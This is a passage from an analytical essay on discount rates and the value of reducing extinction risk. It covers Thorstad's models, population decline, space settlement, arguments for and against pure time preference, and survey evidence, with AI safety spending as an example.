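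3. The action is therefore worth f × r × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels because a higher risk means more risk to remove but a shorter future to save. Halving a 20 percent risk is therefore worth exactly as much as halving a 2 percent risk, and removing all of this century's risk is worth one century, or 100 world-years.

Break-even probabilities measure risk reduction in percentage points, and on that measure the model is even less favorable to pessimists. A cut of f points is worth fv/r, which falls as the risk per century, r, rises. If every century carries a 20 percent risk, a cut of 0.1 points gains half a world-year. If the risk is 0.2 percent, the same cut gains 50 world-years.

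Thorstad concludes that high estimates of extinction risk weaken the case for astronomical stakes. Such estimates also have some of the same effect as a pure rate of time preference. A constant risk of 20 percent a century acts like a discount rate of 0.22 percent a year, so a planner with δ = 0 who believes in that risk values the future at about 448 world-years, or 12 present generations. Philosophers who find pure time preference indefensible could reach a modest multiplier this way.

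Economic growth does not make reducing extinction risk very valuable if the risk stays high in every century. If this century is worth v and each later century is worth v more than the one before, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20 percent per century, and 50v when it is 0.2 percent. A lasting reduction does not change this conclusion. If every century is worth v, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in all of them is worth only five-ninths of v.

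These factors can greatly change a real estimate. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) reworks a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie about a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1 percent. They assume that, without an extinction, 10 billion people will live on Earth for a million years. At a biological risk of 2 percent a century, the programme saves a year of life for 12.5 cents. With a total extinction risk of 20 percent a century, the price rises to $50. If the programme also affects only the present century, the price rises to $250.

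That is 2,000 times the original figure. Even so, many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the programme still passes the test they use for ordinary spending. It fails only when compared with the best global health charities, which Thorstad estimates can save a year of life for about $100.

### If the danger passes

The Simple Model assumes that the world stays as dangerous as it is now. Ord and others reply that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. They argue that new technology has given people the power to destroy themselves before they have learned to control it, and that once they learn, the risk will fall to a low level and stay there.

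Thorstad works out what this would do. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for N centuries and r_l after that. A cut of a fraction f in this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − r_l)/r_l

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and can't exceed v. The second part is the value of a better chance of reaching the safe period, and it can be very large. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 percent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, or 1,600 world-years. If the later risk is 0.01 percent, the same cut is worth ten times as much.

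But the gain shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer. With a later risk of 0.1 percent, the gain is 8.3 centuries if the danger lasts five centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

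Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. Some people expect humanity to become wiser, but he finds little detail on how that would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. For example, a world government would answer to at most about twenty times as many people as the governments of the largest countries do now, so uniting countries could make safety at most about twenty times as important. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety and drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that technology drives the worst risks more than consumption does, that safety research can itself be dangerous, and that countries spend too little on safety that benefits everyone. Colonies on other planets would protect against asteroids, but he doubts that a few Martian settlers could hold out against a hostile superintelligence.

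Clancy offers some evidence that dangers do subside. He calculates from the tournament forecasts that the domain experts expect the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of people to rise from 0.18 percent before 2030 to 0.41 percent before 2050, and then to fall by nearly 70 percent, to 0.13 percent. The superforecasters expect a much smaller fall, from 0.06 to 0.05 percent. Clancy also notes how quickly scientists turned to Covid-19, which accounted for roughly 5 percent of new papers after May 2020. This evidence supports some decline, but the table of perils assumes that risk falls 200-fold, from 20 percent a century to 0.1 percent.

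Thorstad leaves out an argument that matters a great deal for AI. Advanced AI could itself end the time of perils by putting a single capable authority in charge of managing the other risks. The break-even probability for AI safety depends on the value of a future in which humanity has survived AI, so the relevant h is the hazard in that future. That hazard could be much lower than today's, or higher if AI makes weapons easier to build.

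Pure time preference largely determines how much this dispute matters. The table shows the value of a steady future, in world-years, under three paths for the other extinction risks.

| Other extinction risks | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 1,000 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 20% a century for ever | 448 | 309 | 82 | 31.0 |
| 20% a century for two centuries, then 0.1% | 64,000 | 666 | 83 | 31.0 |

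Whether we live in a "time of perils", when extinction risk is high but will later fall, matters much to the value of the future only if the rate of pure time preference is very low. With no pure time preference, the future is worth over 140 times as much if the danger passes after two centuries as it is if the danger persists. At a rate of 0.1 percent it is worth about twice as much, and at 1 percent or more there is almost no difference.

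### Population growth and decline

World-years assume today's population, so a year with twice as many equally well-off people counts as two. If the population grows at a rate n, the welfare of year t is multiplied by e^(nt), which works against the other two rates. A steady quality of life is then worth

1/(δ + h − n)

The denominator is the effective rate, the rate at which the value of future years shrinks. With population growth of 0.5 percent a year and no other risks, the future is worth 200 world-years at a pure rate of 1 percent and 40 at 3 percent. At a pure rate of 0.1 percent, the effective rate is negative and the total grows without limit. No population can grow like that forever, because after 10,000 years at 0.5 percent there would be about 4 × 10³¹ people.

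Population decline is the more likely problem. If the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year permanently, the effective rate is half a percentage point higher than δ + h. With no other extinction risks (h = 0), the future is worth 167 world-years at a pure rate of 0.1 percent, 67 at 1 percent, 29 at 3 percent, and only 200 even at zero. People alive today have 40 undiscounted world-years of their own, so the multiplier is 5 for a planner who cares equally about everyone who will ever live.

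Demographers have good reasons to expect the population to decline. According to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, average birth rates have fallen from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2, and two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is below 2. The United Nations still expects the population to grow for decades, because the large generations born when birth rates were higher are now having children (Economics Observatory, *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*). The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) gives the UN's expected peak as 10.3 billion people in 2084, and Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reported the same peak size this July.

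World population may peak much sooner. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argued that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. Their abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), covers 236 countries since 1950. Country-specific trends are negative in 219 of them, and none is levelling off. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect the peak in 2056, and the Russian news site RZN.info's *Axios* (2026), relaying an Axios report, puts it at about 9 billion. The same item cites a US Census Bureau projection of 10.23 billion for 2060, so official forecasters still disagree with them.

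Population after the peak affects the multiplier more than the date of the peak does. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Even at 1.8 births, the number is about 30 billion. At 80 years each, 20 to 30 billion lives come to between 190 and 290 world-years. Adding the 40 world-years left to people now alive, then dividing by 40, gives a multiplier of about 6 to 8 at a pure rate of zero. Thorstad notes that William MacAskill has imagined 500 million more years at 10 billion people, which would make the future worth hundreds of millions of world-years.

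If replacement takes 2.1 births per woman and generations are 30 years apart, a population with a fertility rate of 1.8 shrinks by about 0.5 percent a year, and one with a rate of 1.66 shrinks by about 0.8 percent. At 1.0, the lowest rate that Geruso and Spears consider, the population would shrink by about 2.5 percent a year.

The next table shows the value of the future in world-years under the different assumptions, with the multiplier in brackets. The population paths start at 8.3 billion people, rise to the projected peak and then fall by 0.5 percent a year forever.

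| Assumption | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady future | 1,000 (25.7) | 100 (3.2) | 33 (1.6) |
| Incomes grow 1% a year, logarithmic welfare | 5,995 (136) | 150 (4.3) | 39 (1.7) |
| Incomes grow 1% a year, welfare levels off | 1,152 (28.5) | 108 (3.4) | 35 (1.6) |
| Hazard rate of 0.2% a year | 333 (9.0) | 83 (2.8) | 31 (1.6) |
| Population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084 | 258 (6.6) | 95 (3.0) | 36 (1.7) |
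| Population peaks at 9 billion in 2056 | 206 (5.3) | 81 (2.6) | 33 (1.6) |
| Peak in 2084 and a hazard rate of 0.2% | 190 (5.1) | 82 (2.8) | 34 (1.7) |

In the last row, the multiplier at the lowest pure rate is only three times the multiplier at the highest, compared with 16 times for a steady future. At a pure rate of 0.1 percent, the $400 billion programme would have to cut the probability of extinction by about 1 in 44,000, compared with 1 in 218,000 for a steady future. At 3 percent, the required cut is about 1 in 14,000 in either case. So anyone who expects a shrinking population and a dangerous world can disagree with Stern or Nordhaus about the pure rate without getting a very different answer.

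### Will the decline last?

A population that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year from 10.3 billion would fall to about 70 million after a thousand years and die out after about 4,600. A few decades of falling birth rates are weak evidence for such a long decline. If the population stops shrinking at any size, the ceiling of 200 world-years disappears for a planner with δ = 0. If it peaks in 2084, falls to 1 billion and stays there, the future is worth 317 world-years instead of 258 at a pure rate of 0.1 percent. At 1 percent the difference is only 0.02 of a world-year, because the population takes over five centuries to reach 1 billion and by then the weights are tiny.

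Thorstad considers two reasons why birth rates might recover. The first is that groups that have many children could become a growing share of humanity. But fertility is falling fast even in those groups, children don't reliably copy their parents' family size, and the groups would need many centuries to become a large share. The second is that technology could make raising children easier. But birth rates fell even as washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment and much shorter working hours arrived, so another invention might not help. These objections are reasons to doubt a recovery within the next century or two, but they are much weaker evidence about the year 4000.

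A permanent population decline also narrows the gap between extinction and lesser disasters. Thorstad cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden in which a war or famine in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by an amount within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction. When few people are still to come, the population at the start of the decline affects the size of every later generation, so a disaster that kills a third of humanity might also prevent about a third of future lives.

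### Settling other stars

The most optimistic case for a large population has people leaving Earth. Thorstad discusses a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity starts settling the stars within a thousand years and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each settled star adds 5 percent of the welfare of the Earth today. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, and cubic growth is always slower in the end than the exponential fall of the weights. The total therefore stays finite at any positive effective rate. For the number of stars, the calculation uses a density of 25 per million cubic light-years inside our galaxy. (A footnote in Thorstad's paper swaps this figure with the one for the space outside.)

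If settlement starts in a thousand years, it is worth about 11,600 world-years at an effective rate of 0.1 percent, more than ten times as much as a steady Earth. Adding a hazard rate of 0.2 percent to that pure rate cuts the value to 19 world-years. At a pure rate of 1 percent, settlement is worth less than a thousandth of a world-year. The value falls so steeply because discounting over the thousand-year wait shrinks it exponentially as the effective rate rises, and cubic growth adds a factor inversely proportional to the fourth power of that rate.

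The speed of expansion matters almost as much. Thorstad argues that colonists would wait about a thousand years on each new planet, until it became crowded, before sending out more ships. With stars five light-years apart, that slows expansion to one two-hundredth of the speed of light. This reduces the number of settled stars at any given date by a factor of 8,000, and at an effective rate of 0.1 percent the settlements are worth 1.4 world-years.

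## Arguments for and against each rate

Knowing exactly how the future will go would not settle which pure rate to use. Most philosophers who write about the question defend zero. Stern's rate of 0.1 percent represents the chance of extinction. Arguments for 1 percent or more appeal to ties between people or to market interest rates. Several of these arguments, even if they succeed, support something other than a constant rate.

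### The case for zero

The main argument for a zero rate is short:

1. A person's welfare is equally valuable whoever they are and wherever they live.
2. The date at which they live is no more relevant than the place.
3. So equal amounts of welfare are equally valuable at every date.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness", and Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, quote both and restate the point in terms of lives. At 2 percent a year, a life that starts in 35 years counts half as much as an identical life starting now. People who reject utilitarianism often agree. Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* cites John Rawls,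 the most prominent critic of utilitarianism in the last century, who also saw no grounds for pure time preference.

Ramsey's view is less clear than the famous phrase suggests. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, cite another passage, published in 1931, where he wrote that he saw time in perspective, as he saw space, and that the end of the world, discounted at a compound rate, had almost no present value.

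Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that at a rate of 1 percent, Tutankhamun should have cared more about the suffering of one contemporary than about that of everyone alive today. This understates the effect. Tutankhamun died about 3,350 years ago, and e^33.5 is about 350 trillion, so one Egyptian would have outweighed 43,000 worlds as populous as ours. At Stern's rate of 0.1 percent, one Egyptian would have outweighed 28 people. The example is a very strong objection to a rate of 1 percent but a much weaker one to Stern's.

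Greaves adds an argument from the Pareto principle, the rule that a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Suppose Sarah could live 50 good years starting now or 60 equally good years starting in a century, and everyone else's life would go the same either way. The later life is better for her, but a planner who discounts lives from birth at 1 percent a year values it at 22 years (60 × 0.37) and so prefers the earlier one. Clinics have implanted embryos after thirty years in storage, which weakens the objection that nobody chooses their century. Over a thirty-year delay, the same planner would prefer the earlier birth unless the later life were at least 35 percent better.

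A positive rate also needs a starting date. If it applies to the past as well as the future, deaths in the distant past were worse than deaths now, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, the ranking of events changes as time passes. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, people who lived before Caesar would have judged his wars worse than the world wars, and could have foreseen that we would find that absurd. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, replies that those people could only guess at the future, while we know what happened. That reply works for a rate that represents uncertainty, but a rate of pure time preference changes the ranking even when both groups have the same information. Greaves considers the inconsistency fairly mild, because the planner may foresee regretting a decision but never expects to reverse it before it takes effect.

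### What zero would demand of people now

The economist Kenneth Arrow, building on work by Tjalling Koopmans, argued that a zero rate asks too much:

1. Suppose only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up brings a small gain to every later generation, forever.
2. With no discounting, the gains add up to infinity, while the first generation's loss is finite.
3. So however much the first generation has given up, short of everything, it should give up more.
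4. No generation has a duty to do that, so the rate must be positive.

Arrow called the result of a zero rate "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Greaves reports that Arrow calculated that, even in less extreme cases, a zero rate would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income.

A simple model gives about the same figure. If capital earns a return R and society saves a share s of its income, income grows at the rate sR. The savings rate is best when the return equals the Ramsey rate, so R = δ + ηsR, which gives s = (R − δ)/(ηR). With δ = 0, s is 1/η, or two-thirds when η is 1.5. The table shows the best savings rate when capital earns 5 percent.

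| Pure rate (δ) | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 65% | 49% | 33% |
| 1% | 80% | 53% | 40% | 27% |
| 3% | 40% | 27% | 20% | 13% |

The world saves roughly a quarter of its income. If that is about as much as anyone can reasonably ask, a pure rate of 1 percent does little to bring the optimal savings rate down to a reasonable level at ordinary values of η. The argument therefore supports either a pure rate of about 3 percent or a high η. Greaves lists economists, including Partha Dasgupta, who choose a high η and keep the pure rate at zero. Others point out that technical progress makes future people richer without any saving, which also lowers the optimal savings rate.

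A higher η lowers the value of an extra dollar to people who are already rich, which weakens the case for saving for them. It doesn't weaken the case for preventing extinction in the same way, because extinction takes away their whole lives, and a year of life remains valuable however little an extra dollar adds to it. With δ = 0 and an endless future, the value of preventing extinction is unlimited whatever η is.

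Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit offered a different reply to Arrow. They argued that even if future welfare is as valuable as present welfare, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to produce as much value as possible. Parents may put their own children first without believing that other children matter less. A government could therefore set δ at zero and separately limit what it asks of people now, for example by capping spending on AI safety at a share of GDP. The cap would then determine the budget, and the break-even probability would have almost no effect on it.

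Greaves notes that Arrow's objection is stronger than the familiar complaint that utilitarianism makes the rich give away too much, because saving for later generations usually means that poorer people give to richer ones. Mintz-Woo's version of the objection is that future people may outnumber us so vastly that not discounting the future would make everyone alive its slave.

### Why infinity does not point to a particular rate

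Koopmans also considered a planner who wants to rank every possible endless stream of welfare, give similar streams similar ranks, and count any improvement for one generation as an improvement overall. He showed that such a planner must give later generations less weight, at least in some cases.

The break-even formula has a cruder version of this problem. With an infinite multiplier, p* = C/(MNv) is zero, so any programme that reduces the risk at all passes. A $400 billion programme and a $400 trillion programme both pass, even if each cuts the risk by one part in a trillion trillion.

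Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that Koopmans was writing about a single consumer planning their own spending, although Arrow applied the result to generations. Others say that humanity will certainly die out some day, so no real decision involves an infinite future. Dasgupta gives the strongest reply, which is that any positive rate satisfies the theorems, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent a year. At that rate M is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁰, and the $400 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 1 in 2 × 10¹⁰⁴. So the theorems rule out a rate of exactly zero, but they are no reason to prefer 1 percent to a rate too small to have any practical effect.

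### The chance of extinction as a discount rate

Stern agreed with the case for a zero rate, except that he allowed for the risk of extinction. A constant yearly risk of 0.1 percent gives humanity a 90.5 percent chance of surviving a century and a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, call any such estimate extraordinarily speculative. Beard and Kaczmarek note that if the 0.1 percent figure is right, people are more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

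Chichilnisky and colleagues, one of whom is Stern himself, give the practice a formal defence:

1. A fair planner chooses as if they had an equal chance of turning out to be any person. The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi proposed this test.
2. With endless generations, no lottery can give everyone the same chance. Infinitely many equal chances add up either to zero or to infinity, never to 1.
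3. The planner can still give everyone the same chance on the condition that humanity survives until they are born. A person born in year t then has an overall chance of νσₜ, where σₜ is the probability that humanity survives to year t and ν (nu) is the same for everybody.
4. The planner who maximises expected welfare in this lottery weights each generation's welfare by σₜ. If the yearly risk is constant, that weight is e^(−ht).

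The lottery exists only if the expected number of people is finite. A steady population of 8.3 billion in which everyone lives to 80 has about 104 million births a year, so at an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, the expected number of future births is 104 billion. If the population grew by 0.5 percent a year forever, the expected number would be infinite and the lottery would not exist. The proof also assumes that welfare has upper and lower limits and that never existing counts as zero. Anyone who denies that adding happy people makes the world better will reject the last assumption and, as a result, most of the multiplier.

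The defence of Stern's 0.1 percent rate treats extinction risk as something that human action barely affects. Chichilnisky and colleagues mention the ageing sun, asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts. But Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes is only a thousandth of Stern's rate. At that lower rate, a steady future would be worth a million world-years, or 25,000 present generations. To reach 0.1 percent, the planner has to include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that people create and could reduce.

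Mintz-Woo relaxes this condition by allowing discounting for any event whose probability the policy under consideration doesn't change, and after which the policy makes no difference to outcomes. The risk of nuclear war can then justify discounting in the evaluation of an AI policy, even though other policies could prevent such a war. The risk of an AI catastrophe can't, because the policy is meant to prevent it. Stern's 0.1 percent should therefore be reduced by whatever part of it represents AI risk.

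Mintz-Woo's sample rate for climate policy is about 0.12 percent. It consists of 0.1 percent for extinction, 0.01 percent for the chance that people leave Earth and 0.01 percent for the chance that they stay but become immune to the climate, perhaps inside domes. Only the extinction part carries over to AI risk. Settlers on Mars may no longer care about the Earth's climate, but they would exist only if humanity had survived AI, so a policy that prevented extinction would still matter to them.

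He also suggests an annual extinction rate of 0.05 to 0.42 percent and mistakenly equates the top of that range with even odds of extinction by 2100. Over the 81 years from 2019, a rate of 0.42 percent implies a 29 percent chance of extinction, and even odds would require 0.86 percent.

Broome and Parfit would rather keep δ at zero and assign a probability to each possible future. If the analyst calculates correctly, this gives the same answer as a positive rate that accounts for extinction risk. Mintz-Woo prefers the rate because it saves the analyst from deciding how good or bad extinction is. That advantage mostly disappears for AI risk, where the analyst has to value extinction anyway.

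Listing the futures makes it easier to avoid counting extinction risk twice. With a risk of 0.2 percent a year from causes other than AI and no pure time preference, the multiplier is 13.2. Stern's 0.1 percent is itself an allowance for extinction risk, so adding it as a time preference counts that risk twice and wrongly cuts the multiplier by about a third, to 9.0.

Graciela Chichilnisky, a co-author of the formal defence, also objects to every discounted sum. She calls it a "dictatorship of the present" because once the sum ranks one future above another, nothing that happens to sufficiently distant generations can reverse the ranking. Her alternative adds a term for how well people live in the limit, as time goes to infinity, with a fixed weight that discounting doesn't reduce. Extinction would always forfeit that term. But the theory leaves the planner to choose the weight, so it can't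 give a multiplier by itself.

### Partiality towards people close to us

Most defenders of a higher rate accept that welfare is equally valuable at all times but deny that we must care about everyone equally:

1. People may, and perhaps should, care more about those to whom they have special ties, such as family.
2. Such ties weaken as generations pass.
3. So the present generation may give later generations less and less weight.

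Philosophers call reasons of this kind agent-relative, because they depend on who is acting. Beckerman and Hepburn trace the approach to David Hume and say it probably matches public attitudes around the world. They criticise the Stern Review for ignoring it. But Hepburn (2007), in *The economics and ethics of Stern discounting*, finds it inappropriate for somebody who decides on behalf of the whole world, while Beckerman finds it appealing even then.

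Mogensen gives the most careful defence of a positive rate. The philosopher Simon Caney had argued that the date of someone's birth can't raise or lower their moral status. Mogensen replies that partiality doesn't require a difference in moral status. He cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking that other people have a lower status.

That still leaves the problem of strangers, since a planner in Norway has no closer ties to a child in Peru today than to one born there in 2200. Mogensen responds by asking what all living people owe as a group. The next generation are the group's children and the one after that its grandchildren, so no future person is a stranger to the group.

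One of Parfit's two objections was that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm on people. Mogensen disagrees, since most people think it would be worse to divert a runaway trolley onto your own child than onto a stranger. If Parfit is right, a government that pays for AI safety research may favour those close to it, because it is protecting people from a danger. But on his view a company that builds a dangerous system is imposing the risk, so it couldn't excuse itself by saying that most of the possible victims are distant descendants.

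Parfit also objected that kinship would justify only a rate that declines with time. Mogensen finds neither objection convincing, but this one has large consequences for the multiplier. A great-grandchild may matter less to us than a child, but a descendant 40 generations away is hardly closer to us than one 41 generations away. Most people also think they owe something to complete strangers. If so, the weight of later generations should fall towards the weight we owe strangers and then stay there.

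To see the effect, suppose that the part of a person's weight that comes from kinship halves with every 30-year generation, while a part w, owed to anyone at all, never falls. Someone born b years from now has the weight

w + (1 − w) × 2^(−b/30)

If w is zero, this is a constant rate of 2.3 percent applied to dates of birth. If w is positive, the total weight of an endless future is infinite, as it is at a rate of zero. Adding a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year makes the total finite. The table also includes a simpler kind of partiality, in which everyone not yet born gets the same weight w, whenever they are born.

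| Multiplier, steady population | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship fades to w, no extinction risk | 2.1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Kinship fades to w, 0.1% yearly extinction risk | 2.0 | 4.4 | 13.8 | 25.7 |
| Single drop to w, 0.1% yearly extinction risk | 1.0 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 25.7 |

A single drop that gives each unborn person 9 percent of the weight of a living one produces the same multiplier, 3.2, as a pure rate of 1 percent, but it spreads the value differently over time. At 1 percent, almost nothing after the first five centuries counts. With the single drop, 61 percent of the unborn people's total weight lies beyond that point, because only extinction risk reduces their weight over time. So someone who accepts partiality should care how long humanity survives, even if their multiplier is the same as that of someone who uses the 1 percent rate.

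Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that anyone who gives unborn people no weight should use a rate that reflects mortality, currently about 0.8 percent a year, because the people they count are gradually dying. But a constant rate of 0.8 percent gives the future too much weight on this view. It makes an endless future worth 125 world-years, while the people alive now have only about 40 years left on average. After 60 years, it still gives welfare 62 percent of its weight, but in the steady population only a quarter of today's people would be left. This happens because births keep a whole population young and its death rate fairly low, while the death rate of a fixed group rises until none remain. A planner who counts only present people should use their stake, G, directly.

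### Arguments from our place in time

Harry Lloyd, a philosopher whose view Beard and Kaczmarek summarise, thinks we have special duties towards people who share our moral burdens. Two people alive now share more of the region of space and time that their actions can affect than either shares with somebody born later. In his example, a woman can disarm only one of two missiles. One will hit a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years. Lloyd thinks she has a stronger duty to the first town. Discounting future lives at any pure rate above 0.26 percent a year would also favour the first town.

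Beard and Kaczmarek are unconvinced by the argument from shared burdens. A man's ex-wife shares his duties to their children, but in a fire he should save his daughter before his ex-wife. It is also hard to derive a rate from the argument. Suppose that our duty to a person is proportional to the size of the region we share with them, and that the reachable future lasts a billion years. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a person at the same place t years from now shares a fraction (1 − t/1,000,000,000)⁴ of our region. For somebody born a century from now, the fraction is only 0.00004 percent below 1, so the argument, taken literally, supports practically no discounting.

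Their own argument starts from the fact that causes work in only one direction:

1. Only people alive now can help people alive now, while future people can receive help from us and from their contemporaries.
2. Everyone should receive an equal amount of care.
3. So if we cared equally about everyone, future people would receive more care than present people, and we should make up for that by caring more about the present.

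They illustrate this with two mineshafts joined by a one-way tunnel. Miners in shaft A can help people in either shaft, but miners in shaft B can help only people in B. They think a miner in A who can rescue only one person should favour someone trapped in A, because miners in B can't reach that person.

The argument supports some favouritism but no particular rate. Suppose each generation has the same amount of care to give, and everyone must receive an equal amount, as large as possible. The first generation can receive care only from itself, so it would have to give all its care to its own members, and so would every later generation. Future people would then get no weight, which is far more favouritism than Beard and Kaczmarek want. Milder versions of equality allow many patterns of weights, and nothing in the argument singles out a constant yearly percentage.

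Extinction also reverses the mineshaft argument. The miners in B can do without us because other people can rescue them, but only people alive now can prevent an AI catastrophe in 2035, so by the same reasoning future people depend on us entirely.

Beard and Kaczmarek also think it unfair to make us help later generations just because, by investing early, we can often do it more cheaply than they could themselves. They propose that present people should bear a cost for the future only if the benefit exceeds the cost plus the interest it would have earned at the long-term rate. But that test applies to resources and includes growth, so it yields a consumption discount rate, r, and has no bearing on δ.

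They conclude that a pure time preference would only slightly weaken the case for reducing existential risk, and that it would make securing a future more important relative to maximising total welfare in it. The second claim is plausible, but the first depends on a rate that they never give. At 1 percent, justifying the same cost requires a reduction in risk eight times as large as at 0.1 percent.

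### Reading the rate from markets

Nordhaus and Weitzman fit the discount rate to how people actually save and invest. The Ramsey rule then gives δ from r, η and g. The usual defence of this approach is the democratic argument that a government should trade present for future consumption as its citizens do.

With r at 5 percent and growth at 2 percent, Nordhaus's choice of η = 2 gives δ = 1 percent, but η = 1 would give 3 percent and η = 2.5 would give zero. The same market return is therefore compatible with a multiplier of 1.6, 3.2 or infinity. Weitzman's figures of 2 percent for δ, 2 for η and 2 percent for g have the same weakness, because with η = 3 and the same 6 percent return, δ would be zero.

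Nordhaus and Stern argued over this point. Nordhaus suggested that η could be 3, and Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor replied that anyone who believed this should favour enormous transfers to the poor. If one person has a fifth of another's income, η = 3 makes a dollar worth 5³ = 125 times as much to the poorer one, so a transfer would be worthwhile even if more than 99 percent of the money were lost on the way. Few people accept that, but moderate values of η, between 1 and 2, leave δ anywhere from 1 to 3 percent when r is 5 percent, so ruling out extreme values of η doesn't settle the value of δ.

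Chichilnisky and colleagues reject the appeal to markets because market rates result from many private choices in very imperfect capital markets and don't show what is ethically right. Somebody who spends today instead of saving for old age is being impatient about their own life, and we can infer little from this about how much their great-grandchildren should count. Greaves adds that market rates reflect private investors' returns, while a government should also count gains and losses to everybody else.

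Beckerman and Hepburn also warn against rates chosen by elites or "philosopher kings". A government that ignored the public's preferences altogether would need another source of authority for its choice of δ. But market evidence is limited, because few loans run for more than fifty years and future people can't bid in today's markets. A planner who applies a market rate to the year 2500 has to assume that the rate stays constant, which the evidence doesn't support.

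### What economists and the public say

If none of the arguments is decisive, one might ask which rate people accept. Greaves describes how Weitzman surveyed 2,160 economists, but he asked about the overall discount rate, so their answers don't isolate δ.

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and three co-authors surveyed more than 200 economists who had published on discounting, and asked about each component of the discount rate separately. Of the economists, 180 gave a figure for the pure rate. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent, the mean was 1.1 percent and the highest was 8 percent. In a steady world, the median gives a multiplier of 5.7 and the mean gives 3.0, while zero gives no finite multiplier. They agreed much more closely on the overall rate, and over three-quarters found 2 percent acceptable.

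Frikk Nesje and the same team then extended the survey to philosophers in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023). Agreement about climate policy doesn't imply agreement about extinction risk. Climate policy depends on the overall rate, so a low δ and a high η can support the same policy as a high δ and a low η. The value of preventing extinction depends far more on δ.

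Ordinary people appear much less patient than economists. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Maureen Cropper and her co-authors asked about 3,000 American households to choose between a programme that would save some lives now and an equally costly one that would save more lives later. For the median respondent, saving one person today was as good as saving 6 people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years.

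Those answers imply a pure rate of 7.2 percent a year over the first 25 years but 2.7 percent over the following 75, so no constant rate can reproduce the public's weights. A constant rate of 3.8 percent would fit the second answer, but it would make one life today equal to 2.6 lives in 25 years instead of 6.

Many people who chose to save lives now also expected society to find other ways to save the future victims. This forecast about technology would lower the value of a programme to save future lives even for somebody with no time preference, so the rates probably overstate δ.

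The psychologist Shane Frederick doubted that survey answers about present and future lives measured stable values. In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), he asked the question in several ways and got widely different results. People who choose between programmes seem to discount future lives heavily, but when he asked them directly to compare a death now with a death in the future, many judged the two equally bad. A government that wanted to follow public opinion would first have to decide which wording to rely on.

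The questions also concerned people who will exist whichever programme the government picks, whereas extinction would prevent future people from existing. Someone who thinks a death in 2126 is as bad as a death today might still see no loss if the people of 2126 were never born, and these surveys can't measure how many people hold that view.

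## Sensitivity to the rate and uncertainty about it

Neither the arguments nor the surveys settle the pure rate, δ, so a government needs to know how much its answer depends on δ and which multiplier to use if it can't decide between rates.

### How fast the multiplier changes

Economists describe sensitivity with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. For the multiplier, M, this means a rise of 1 percent in the rate itself, for example from 1 to 1.01 percent a year. In an endless steady future with 80-year lives, M is x/(x − 1 + e^(−x)), where x is 80δ. The elasticity follows in four steps:

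1. Whenever δ rises by 1 percent, so does x. The elasticity is therefore x times the slope of ln M.
2. ln M = ln x − ln(x − 1 + e^(−x)).
3. The slope of ln x is 1/x, and the slope of the other logarithm is (1 − e^(−x))/(x − 1 + e^(−x)).
4. Multiplying by x gives 1 − x(1 − e^(−x))/(x − 1 + e^(−x)), which equals 1 − M(1 − e^(−x)).

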